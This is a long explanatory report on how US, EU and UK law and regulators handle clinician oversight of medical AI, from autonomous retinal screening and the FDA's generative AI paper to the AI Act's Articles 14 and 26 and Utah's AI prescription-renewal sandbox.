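In April 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, the autonomous eye screening system in Sánchez's review. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software recommends seeing an eye specialist if it detects more than mild retinopathy, and another screening in 12 months if it does not. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

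Abràmoff and colleagues published the pivotal trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. The 900 participants came from 10 primary care sites and had no known retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had no previous experience of retinal imaging and received brief training. The researchers compared the software's results with those of expert graders at a specialist reading centre, who had more extensive photographs and detailed scans of the retina. The company had to show that sensitivity was above 85% and specificity above 82.5%, thresholds it had agreed in advance. The system passed both, with the 87.2% and 90.7% given earlier. (The FDA's announcement gives slightly different figures, 87.4% and 89.5%.)

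The FDA could allow the software to be used without a clinician reading the images because the trial had tested the whole process that way, in the kind of clinic that would use it. The software also had a narrow task and did not have to give a result for every patient. Its label specifies the camera and excludes people already diagnosed with retinopathy. The FDA also noted that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year, so for many of them the realistic alternative was no examination.

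Clinicians still catch the software's false positives, because a patient it wrongly flags goes to a specialist, who examines the eyes and finds no serious disease. But at 87.2% sensitivity, the software misses about 13 of every 100 people with the condition, and nobody looks again until their next screening. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, which makes the wait more tolerable than it would be for a suspected stroke.

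In 2020 a competing system, EyeArt, reached the market through the 510(k) route by comparison with IDx-DR, its predicate. The FDA has been slower to allow AI to read other kinds of medical images without a clinician, while in Europe software already reports some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

### UpDoc: a language model with a fixed dosing rule

On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. According to McGuireWoods, a law firm, the company announced the clearance only on 25 June 2026 and described its product as the first medical device software with patient-facing language models. Under the indications for use in the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, UpDoc is "intended to provide medication management for patients aged 18 years and older" with type 2 diabetes.

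The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record classes the insulin app as a drug dose calculator. Patients talk to it by voice or text, and a language model handles the conversation. According to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, an analysis by a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, clinicians set the dosing instructions, glucose targets and safety protocols, and a fixed algorithm works out the insulin instructions from those settings. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes this design as keeping the AI "on a short leash".

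The clinician therefore contributes mainly by writing the rules before the system produces any output. This guards well against a language model inventing a dose, but less well against a mistake in the conversation, such as recording a glucose reading of 180 as 118. The algorithm could then apply the clinician's rule correctly to the wrong number, and the patient might be the only person able to notice.

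It is not settled whether UpDoc counts as a generative AI device. After the August discussion paper came out, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. One possible explanation is the FDA's 2024 definition, which requires generative AI to be integral to a device's output or functionality. The agency may regard the dosing algorithm as the device's essential part and the language model as its interface. The FDA has not publicly explained the discrepancy with the company's claim, so the description of the device as the "first" rests on the company's word.

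The FDA also cleared UpDoc's change control plan, which describes future modifications the company can make without a new application. The plan matters more for software with a language model than for a simple calculator, because developers replace language models often. In its clearance letter, the FDA still requires a new notification for a major change to the intended use, so UpDoc could not use the plan to let the model choose doses by itself.

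### Software that drafts X-ray reports

Radiologists may soon have to check whole draft reports as well as marks on images. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two tools that analyse a chest X-ray and write preliminary report text for a radiologist to review. Both received breakthrough device designation in 2026. Cognita Chest X-Ray, from a subsidiary of the radiology group Radiology Partners, received it in March, and Aidoc announced in June that its First Read had received it.

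Designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and faster attention during development, when a device may offer better diagnosis or treatment of a serious condition. It is not clearance or approval, so neither tool can yet be sold in the United States on the basis of its designation. The FDA does not normally publish a designation before it authorises the device, so the public record at this stage consists of company announcements.

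A multi-reader study of a report-drafting tool would be harder to design than OsteoDetect's, because a drafted report can be wrong in many places, whereas a wrist fracture is either present or absent. Radiologists can check each statement in the draft against the X-ray, but to find omissions they have to read the image as if there were no draft, which takes away much of the time saved.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

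The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August applies to such products. On the paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. The agency also leaves open whether the ideas would fit within its current legal powers.

The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on two axes. One axis is how independently the function acts, and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists its four steps:

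- giving information without directing the user;
- directing the user to an action;
- taking an action under a clinician's supervision;
- acting fully autonomously.

The other axis is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output, ranging from limited to severe. Lenz compares the two axes to standard device risk management, which weighs the probability of harm against its severity. As oversight decreases, wrong outputs become more likely to do harm.

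Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's examples of AI functions and their risks. A cardiovascular risk score only provides information, while telling someone to seek emergency care directs an action. Advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low for harm, while advice on whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department ranks high. Among software that acts autonomously, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting orders after a stroke for a clot-dissolving drug, which can cause fatal bleeding.

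The FDA would classify an output by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a specific instruction would not make it less directive. A function for patients might rank higher for harm than the same function for doctors, because patients are less able to check the answer. The FDA would also assess whole conversations, since a chat can start with general information and drift into instructions.

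A function ranks lower on the first axis when a clinician supervises it. This ranking assumes that the supervision works, so the FDA would need some way to tell a clinician who examines each proposed order from one who just clicks "approve". According to Mondaq, the agency recognises that users may trust generative AI too much because its answers sound authoritative.

### Assessing a device somewhat as one assesses a doctor

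The FDA is also considering a "competency-based" approach to testing devices, broadly similar to how doctors are assessed. Language models accept open-ended questions, so nobody can test every possible exchange, just as nobody tests doctors on every case they might meet. Medical schools and boards examine doctors' knowledge, supervisors watch them practise, and further assessment follows later.

The first stage would be benchmarking, a large set of tests on the finished product as the company means to deploy it, not on the underlying model alone. Innolitics lists ten elements, among them:

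- whether the device recognises emergencies, without either missing them or sending everyone to hospital;
- whether it stays within its intended scope when a user tries to push it out;
- whether it admits uncertainty and defers to a clinician when it should;
- whether it asks the right follow-up questions and calculates doses correctly;
- whether it works equally well for people with different dialects and levels of literacy.

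Automation bias appears in the list as well, under how the device communicates.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take five forms of increasing rigour. A company could run the device on past patients' data, or run it in a clinic with its outputs hidden from staff. It could have trained actors play patients, or ask clinicians to judge the device's outputs on real cases. The fifth form is a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial. The FDA suggests that not every device would need one.

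Running the device on old data, or on current patients without showing clinicians the output, shows how often it is wrong but not how often a clinician would have stopped the error. Clinicians who judge outputs for a study have been asked to look for faults, unlike a doctor in a busy clinic. Only a study in which clinicians use the device on patients, or a simulation built to resemble one, would show how often they catch its errors under working conditions.

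The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring might include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for decline in performance. Innolitics strongly favours the exchange, arguing that a study before launch captures one version of the model at one moment. It helps companies through FDA review, so it has an interest in a lighter burden. Lenz points out that the FDA has offered a similar exchange before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. If the FDA does make the exchange this time, reviewers would learn more from the samples if they also recorded what the treating clinician did with each wrong output.

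### Responses and next steps

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), dated that day, supported the two axes but asked for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies might place similar devices differently. The Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks to general claims of "competency". It also wants the FDA to consider whether a human reviews the output before clinical action, and how qualified that reviewer is.

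The Chamber's last request is reasonable, since a draft is safer if a specialist reads it. But it would give the company a regulatory benefit for having a reviewer, and the Chamber's letter would be stronger if it also gave evidence of how many errors such reviewers catch.

On 13 October the American Medical Association published a non-binding framework of its own for AI that performs clinical functions. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, its central principle is that an AI system earns clinical authority through evidence and keeps it through demonstrated performance. Accountability would depend on each participant's control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

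Mondaq reports that Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, told STAT that the agency aims to turn the responses into formal guidance, some of it broad and some on particular topics. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Covington expects this to take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, Covington notes, the agency made policy through individual decisions, approving the first change control plans as early as 2020. Its decisions on Cognita's and Aidoc's drafting tools may likewise set policy for generative AI before guidance arrives.

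## What do EU and UK rules require of human oversight?

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software if its maker intends it to diagnose, predict, monitor or treat disease in individual patients. Unlike US law, it has no exemption for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled similarly in 2017, under the directive that the Regulation later replaced. Philips and a French trade association had challenged French rules on prescribing software. One function of the Philips program compared a patient's data with the drugs a doctor wanted to prescribe and warned of interactions, contraindications and excessive doses. The Court held that software with this function is a device even though it does not act directly on the human body. In the United States, a drug interaction warning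 can be exempt from device regulation.

### How Rule 11 classifies software

The Regulation sorts devices into four classes. Under its Rule 11, the class of most software depends on how much harm could follow from a decision based on the information it provides. The examples below come from 2019 guidance by the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national experts.

| Class | Harm that the decision may cause | Example |
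|---|---|---|
| III | Death or irreversible deterioration | Image analysis that guides treatment of acute stroke |
| IIb | Serious deterioration or surgery | A program that diagnoses depression from symptom scores |
| IIa | Less serious harm | A program that ranks chemotherapy options for a patient |
| I | The software does not inform decisions on diagnosis or treatment | An app that calculates fertile days for a user who wants to conceive |

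The maker of class I software declares its own product compliant. From class IIa upwards, the maker must first have the product assessed by a **notified body**, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to check products before sale.

The chemotherapy example resembles the drug-ranking program that the FDA exempts because of what it discloses. In the EU, such a program must be assessed by a notified body no matter how much it discloses.

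The clinician's role can still lower the software's class. The 2019 guidance includes an indicative table that classifies software by how much it contributes to the decision. For a patient in a critical condition, software that makes the diagnosis is in class III, software that drives the clinician's decision is in IIb, and software that only informs it is in IIa. The table uses the manufacturer's stated purpose, so a tool that doctors follow nearly every time may still count as only informing them.

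### Use error and the competence of users

Under the Regulation's safety requirements, makers have to treat the clinician as a possible source of risk as well as a safeguard. They must reduce the risk of use error caused by the device's ergonomics and the setting where it is used, and consider the knowledge, experience and training of the intended users. Software for night shifts in an emergency department should therefore be suitable for a junior doctor who has several other patients waiting.

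Manufacturers must also control risks in a fixed order, first designing them out as far as possible, then adding protective measures such as alarms, and only then using warnings and training. An instruction to check every result is a warning, so it should not replace a design change that would prevent the error.

The rules on reporting incidents cover use error only when it stems from a device's ergonomic features. A display that hides a warning could qualify. A clinician trusting a clear display too much would fit the definition less well, so incident reports may provide little evidence about automation bias. Makers must show that a device performs as intended in normal use and that its benefits outweigh its risks, but the Regulation sets no minimum rate at which clinicians must catch the device's errors.

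### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks of the provider

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains the EU's most explicit rules on human oversight. They cover "high-risk" AI systems and divide the duties between the **provider**, usually the company that makes the system, and the **deployer**, the person or organisation that uses it professionally.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's web page *Article 14*, oversight measures should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the product, for example by showing which part of a scan led to a finding. It can also specify measures for the deployer to take, such as a second reading of certain scans.

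The provider must enable the people who oversee the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capabilities and limitations, and notice faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
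- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

A radiologist who uses a detection aid can already ignore its marks, so most assistive software will meet the override requirement without much redesign. The clause on automation bias is harder to apply. The provider only has to enable the overseer to "remain aware" of the bias, and might argue that a training module or an on-screen notice is enough, even though clinicians who know about automation bias can still fall for it.

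The wording also does not specify how an authority would test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes options ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on how well the oversight works. For a chest X-ray tool, a checklist could confirm that the radiologist has a button to reject the draft. An experiment could measure the catch rate by giving radiologists a mixture of right and wrong drafts and counting how many wrong ones they reject. The experiment would need far more resources, and the Act does not expressly require it.

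Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before a deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some law enforcement and border uses. The rule does not apply to medical diagnosis, though people sometimes mistake it for a general one. Requirements for two people to read a mammogram come from screening rules.

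### The deployer's duty under Article 26

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

This makes oversight a staffing matter for hospitals. A hospital that told a trainee to approve an AI tool's reports but did not let the trainee change them would not be giving the trainee the authority that Article 26 requires. Articles 14 and 26 cover competence, information and authority, but they do not mention time. A radiologist with twice the usual number of scans might argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to look at each one, but the text does not specify this.

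### How MDCG 2025-6 joins the two laws

In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group and the Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents member states on the AI Act, issued joint guidance in question-and-answer form. The European Commission announced it as *MDCG 2025-6* (2025).

An AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk under the AI Act if the device rules require a third party, called a notified body, to assess it. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that most AI devices that need a notified body are therefore high-risk, but that the Act does not change their device class. Rule 11 puts software for diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa or above, so most such AI falls under Article 14, while low-risk class I software generally does not.

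Manufacturers can cover both laws with one quality system, one set of technical documents and one assessment, as long as they meet each law's requirements in full. For example, the maker of a sepsis alert could study how nurses misread its display and use the study in both its work on use error and its Article 14 file. The notified body would examine both.

GMP Publishing's *EU Dual Application of MDR/IVDR and AI Act for AI-based Medical Devices* notes that the guidance also separates the AI Act's "deployer" from the device rules' "user". In a hospital, the user is typically the radiologist, who oversees the AI. The hospital is the deployer, so it has to choose and support the overseer. A doctor in private practice may be both. A patient who uses an app at home is a user but not a deployer, because the AI Act's definition of "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use.

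### Which duties apply now

Few of these AI Act duties bind medical device makers or hospitals yet, and EU institutions came close to removing many of them.

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. Section A includes the Medical Device Regulation and its counterpart for laboratory tests, and high-risk AI in products under Section A laws must meet the Act's duties directly. For products under Section B laws, almost none of the Act applies directly, and lawmakers are to write comparable requirements into each sector's own rules.

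On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed revising both device regulations and moving them to Section B, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reported. Article 14 would then no longer have applied directly to medical AI, at least until the Commission added equivalent rules. The European Parliament backed a similar change in a separate bill. Parliament's March 2026 position would have emptied Section A, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026).

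The final law did much less. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, still names the two device regulations as examples of Section A legislation, and the version published in the Official Journal moves only machinery to Section B. When negotiators reached the deal in May, the trade association MedTech Europe complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI had won an exemption "following sustained pressure from Germany" and medical devices had not. AI devices that need a notified body are therefore still high-risk, but their makers have more time to comply.

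| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI literacy duty for providers and deployers begins |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force and softens that duty |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission acts that limit overlapping duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage |
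| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, begin for AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The original date for medical devices was 2 August 2027. Until the new date, an EU hospital that uses AI to read scans has to follow the device rules, national law and the duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers used to have to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff. They now have to "take measures to support" its development and need not guarantee any particular level for any individual, so the duty is a weak basis for expecting clinicians to recognise a wrong output.

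The Commission may also narrow the duties before they start. The Omnibus lets it limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where a product law already gives equal or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. The Commission could therefore decide that the device rules on use error already cover part of Article 14. Treating those rules as a full substitute would be hard to justify, because they do not mention automation bias or a power to override the software. The Commission cannot use this provision to limit Article 26, which requires hospitals to assign competent overseers.

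Older products could be exempt for much longer. The high-risk rules will not cover a system that was on the market before 2 August 2028 unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Because the test applies to the type and model, a company that sells one unit in July 2028 can go on selling identical units without meeting the new duties. The exception also covers operators, including deployers, so a hospital with an older tool would not have Article 26 duties for it either. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exception in 2030, so it could matter a good deal whether a public hospital's software falls in that group.

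The Commission's December 2025 proposal was a separate bill, and the Omnibus did not settle it. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expects the revision of the device regulations to become the main forum for deciding how the two laws fit together. Medical AI could still be moved out of Section A before the duties begin.

### ChestLink: X-ray reports without a radiologist

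EU rules allow some software to issue a result that no clinician reviews. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received a class IIb certificate for ChestLink, which writes the final report on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence. No radiologist reads those images, but radiologists read all the others as usual. Oxipit recommends that a hospital first run the software on past images, then have radiologists check its reports, and only then let it work alone.

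In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, Louis Plesner and colleagues ran the software on chest X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Thoracic radiologists reread the images to establish the right answers. The software kept 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images for a radiologist, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and 616 of the 617 with critical findings. The hospital radiologists' original reports had identified 72.3% of the abnormal images and 93.5% of the critical ones, although radiologists may leave a minor or already known finding out of a report on purpose.

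The software would have saved little work. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images, or 7.8% of all the X-rays. It also cleared ten abnormal images, so about one in 13 of its "normal" reports would have been wrong. One of those ten patients had a critical finding. In general practice, where more patients have healthy lungs, the software should be able to report a larger share of X-rays, and a smaller share of its normal reports should be wrong.

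The study was retrospective, so no patient's care depended on an unreviewed report. One critical miss is too few to estimate the true rate with any precision. In a later study by Plesner's group, which used another company's software, the AI's mistakes were on average more serious for the patient than those in radiologists' reports.

The evidence behind ChestLink's certificate is hard to examine because the EU requires makers to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implantable and class III devices, and ChestLink is neither. The requirement does apply to DERM, which can clear some suspicious skin lesions without a dermatologist and for which Skin Analytics announced a class III certificate in 2025. In the US, the FDA published a summary of its decision on IDx-DR, the autonomous eye screening system.

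ChestLink is on the market because Rule 11 sets a level of scrutiny but does not require a clinician to review each output. Article 14 probably does not require this either. It requires the provider to make oversight possible in proportion to the system's autonomy, and a hospital might meet that standard by auditing a sample of automatic reports, excluding certain patients and keeping the power to switch the software off. These measures would not reliably catch a missed tumour in time. A national law on who may report an X-ray can still prevent a hospital from using the software without a clinician reviewing each report.

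### The UK regulator's position

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on directives that the EU has since replaced. These regulations do not include Rule 11, and manufacturers can place much software in class I without an outside assessment. Northern Ireland follows the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

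The MHRA takes clinician review into account when deciding what counts as a device. Under its software guidance, reference material that a professional uses alongside their own knowledge may not be a device, but software that performs a calculation or interprets data may be one if the professional does not review the raw data. This resembles Criterion 4, but it is one consideration in guidance, not a statutory condition.

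The agency has also clarified how the rules treat "ambient voice" tools, which listen to a consultation and write the notes. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that products intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes "for a clinician to review" are not devices under the current framework. The doctor who signs the note is therefore the main check on it. If the tool leaves out an allergy the patient mentioned, the doctor has to remember the conversation well enough to notice.

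### What the National Commission recommended

In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory body without statutory powers. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its work covered accountability and clinical practice as well as devices, according to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

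The people it consulted wanted human oversight to stay. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* lists this among the main findings of a call for evidence that drew 761 responses. The press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that, in workshops, 78 members of the public ranked accuracy as their top priority and considered human oversight a critical condition for using AI. These consultations recorded what people want and did not test whether oversight makes care safer.

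The Commission's approach to oversight spreads responsibility beyond the clinician. HTN quotes its concern that frontline staff should not be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without support. It recommends contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers that state who is responsible for each risk control. According to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, this is recommendation 28, and recommendation 33 calls for healthcare providers to train staff to use AI. For example, if a company knows that its software often misreads X-rays of patients with pacemakers, the contract could require the company to block those images, or the hospital to send them straight to a radiologist, so that safety does not depend on each doctor remembering the problem.

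The Commission also warned that clinicians could become a "liability sink" when AI goes wrong, much like the "liability sponge" that Elish and Hwang described. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, welcomed the warning but criticised the report for lacking specific recommendations, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*.

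For new AI models the Commission proposes staged authorisation, which it compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A model would start under close supervision and tight limits and gain fuller authorisation as evidence from real use accumulated, which could allow clinicians' supervision to be relaxed gradually. Commissioners had agreed in December 2025 that regulation should prepare now for AI that may match health professionals in many domains, according to the MHRA's *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes*. As with the monitoring that the FDA is considering, the evidence from real use would be more useful if hospitals also recorded what the supervising clinicians corrected.

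Other recommendations address gaps that clinicians currently have to fill. The Commission wants monitoring throughout a device's life, fines for manufacturers that break the rules, and a classification system that deals with the limits of self-declared class I status. It found that manufacturers declare so many AI products class I that regulators have a limited understanding of the products' risks and benefits.

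The MHRA accepted all 44 recommendations, as Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) reported on 10 November. The agency's ten priorities for the next year include risk controls for real-world use, workforce training and stronger checks on products after sale. Accepting the recommendations does not itself change the law, so a company can still supply class I software to clinicians in Great Britain before any outside body has assessed it.

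## Which other laws require a clinician to decide, and who is liable?

Device law covers the software, while US states license clinicians and regulate many health insurers. Some states have recently used those powers to require a clinician's decision where AI is involved. The four laws below all require a clinician's review, but none sets a minimum time for it.

| Law | In force | What the clinician must do | Time set for the review | Standard set for the review |
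|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | 1 January 2025 | Decide whether care is medically necessary before an insurer denies, delays or modifies it | Five business days at most, or 72 hours if urgent | Competence in the clinical issue; must consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |
| Arizona HB 2175 | After 30 June 2026 | Review each insurance denial based on medical necessity | None | "Independent medical judgment" |
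| Illinois HB 1806 | 1 August 2025 | Review and approve AI-written therapy recommendations and treatment plans | None | None |
| Texas SB 1188 | 1 September 2025 | Review all records made with AI, when using AI for diagnosis | None | The Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records |

### Insurers' denials of care

*California SB 1120* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, concerns utilization review, in which an insurer decides whether care that a doctor has requested is medically necessary. Software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. The ban doesn't mention approvals, so an insurer can probably still let software approve a request, although the law's next sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" to a licensed professional. When the insurer refuses a request, it must give the doctor the name and direct telephone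 number of the professional responsible.

The deadlines are meant to prevent delays by insurers, so a reviewer who decides in seconds meets them easily. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months using an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. California's list of things to consider would make such a practice hard to defend, since nobody can read a patient's history in a second. But an inspector would have to ask for the timings to discover it.

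An earlier version of Arizona's bill, as summarized by the Arizona House of Representatives, banned AI denials outright and made it unprofessional conduct to deny a claim without individual review. The enacted version, the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), contains neither provision and never mentions AI. It requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial and not rely "solely" on a recommendation from any other source. A medical director could give an AI recommendation nearly all the weight without relying on it solely, so this standard is looser than Criterion 4, which concerns software on which clinicians do not rely "primarily".

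The Arizona Medical Association, which proposed the Act, fairly describes it as a ban on AI making the final decision (*Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims*, 2025). But existing law already required a medical director to sign and explain each refusal of prior authorisation, according to a summary by the Arizona Legislature (2025). The new Act contains no test for whether a reviewer exercised independent judgment or only signed.

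Neither state's law applies to every health plan, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating self-funded employer plans. Those plans cover most US workers who get insurance through their jobs.

### Therapy and medical records

Illinois has the strictest limits on AI contact with patients. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* lets therapists use AI for scheduling, billing and session notes, but not to hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions, even under supervision. Therabot, the mental health chatbot whose staff check its replies after patients have read them, probably could not operate as a therapy service in Illinois.

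AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. The therapist keeps "full responsibility" for what the system produces, and the state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Because the Act sets no standard for the review, a therapist who approved a plan after a glance could argue that they had complied.

The House committee's version of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* required practitioners to review AI-made records to ensure that the data were accurate, according to a Texas Legislature analysis. A floor amendment instead required review "consistent with medical records standards" developed by the state's medical board, and the enacted law keeps that wording. The board's standards may still require accuracy, but the duty now depends on what the board writes.

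Texas practitioners must also tell patients that they use AI for diagnosis. Penalties run from $5,000 for a negligent violation to $250,000 for knowingly using health information for financial gain. The section sets conditions for using AI "for diagnostic purposes", so it is unclear whether it covers a tool that only writes up the visit.

### Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

Utah has moved in the opposite direction. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox, in which the state agrees not to enforce certain laws against a company while the company tests a product. Doctronic, a telehealth company, is using the sandbox to test a chatbot that renews existing prescriptions. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the terms.

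The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent tests, and applies clinical guidelines. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start a drug or change a dose. Cases outside the guidelines go to a doctor. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can also refer it to a doctor.

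Doctors' involvement shrinks in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review), citing Politico's reporting, puts the first threshold at 250 prescriptions per medication class, which would mean many more checks.

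If doctors found no serious errors in 250 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%. This uses a common statistical rule that the upper 95% limit is three divided by the number of cases. After 1,250 patients without a serious error, the limit would be about 0.24%, or about one in 400.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often the reviewing doctor agrees with the software, but it sets no score that Doctronic must reach before moving to the next phase. Agreement is a weak measure because the doctor sees the AI's decision and may go along with it out of automation bias. A high rate could mean either that the software is accurate or that the doctors aren't checking closely. The test would be better if doctors made their own decision on each request before seeing the AI's.

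Becker's reports that 190 drugs are eligible. The list excludes controlled substances but includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms. The right dose of apixaban can depend on age, weight and kidney function, so a dose that was right last year may be wrong today. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to the patient's health record, and compares the information available in the pilot with what doctors usually have when they renew a prescription.

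About three months after launch, the office updated its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the cases where the software and the doctors disagreed as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst, but the update did not include the rate of disagreement. Outside testers found potential weaknesses when they tried to manipulate the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, and doctors still had to authorise every request.

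The state's medical licensing board objected in a letter, saying it had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). They wanted the programme halted, citing side effects and drug interactions (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

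In July 2026, according to the same report, doctors were still reviewing every refill and the company expected to automate fully soon. The FDA, which might have treated the chatbot as a device, had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to another version of the story, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The 12-month agreement ended on 24 October 2026 unless the office granted the one extension allowed, which could add up to 12 months.

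Utah announced three more pilots on 5 October 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will draft pelvic floor exercise plans, and Nolla Health will prescribe acne treatments rather than only renewing what a doctor has already chosen. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state is also bringing in outside evaluators after criticism of the Doctronic pilot.

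### What hospitals must do about discriminatory tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly all US hospitals and most doctors. A 2024 rule under that section applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI, simple risk formulas and paper flowcharts. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals and practices have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

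The rule does not ban these inputs, since age, for example, often matters medically. It also does not require a clinician to review each output. A hospital might review a kidney function formula that adjusts for race and replace it with one that does not.

The duty to search has a gap, because a tool can discriminate without using race as an input. Obermeyer and colleagues showed this in *Science* in 2019 with software that chose patients for extra care by predicting their future health costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients, the software underestimated their needs, and they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to such a tool, but a hospital that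 searched only for race as an input would not find it. A doctor reviewing one patient's score would be unlikely to notice the bias either, because it appears only across many patients.

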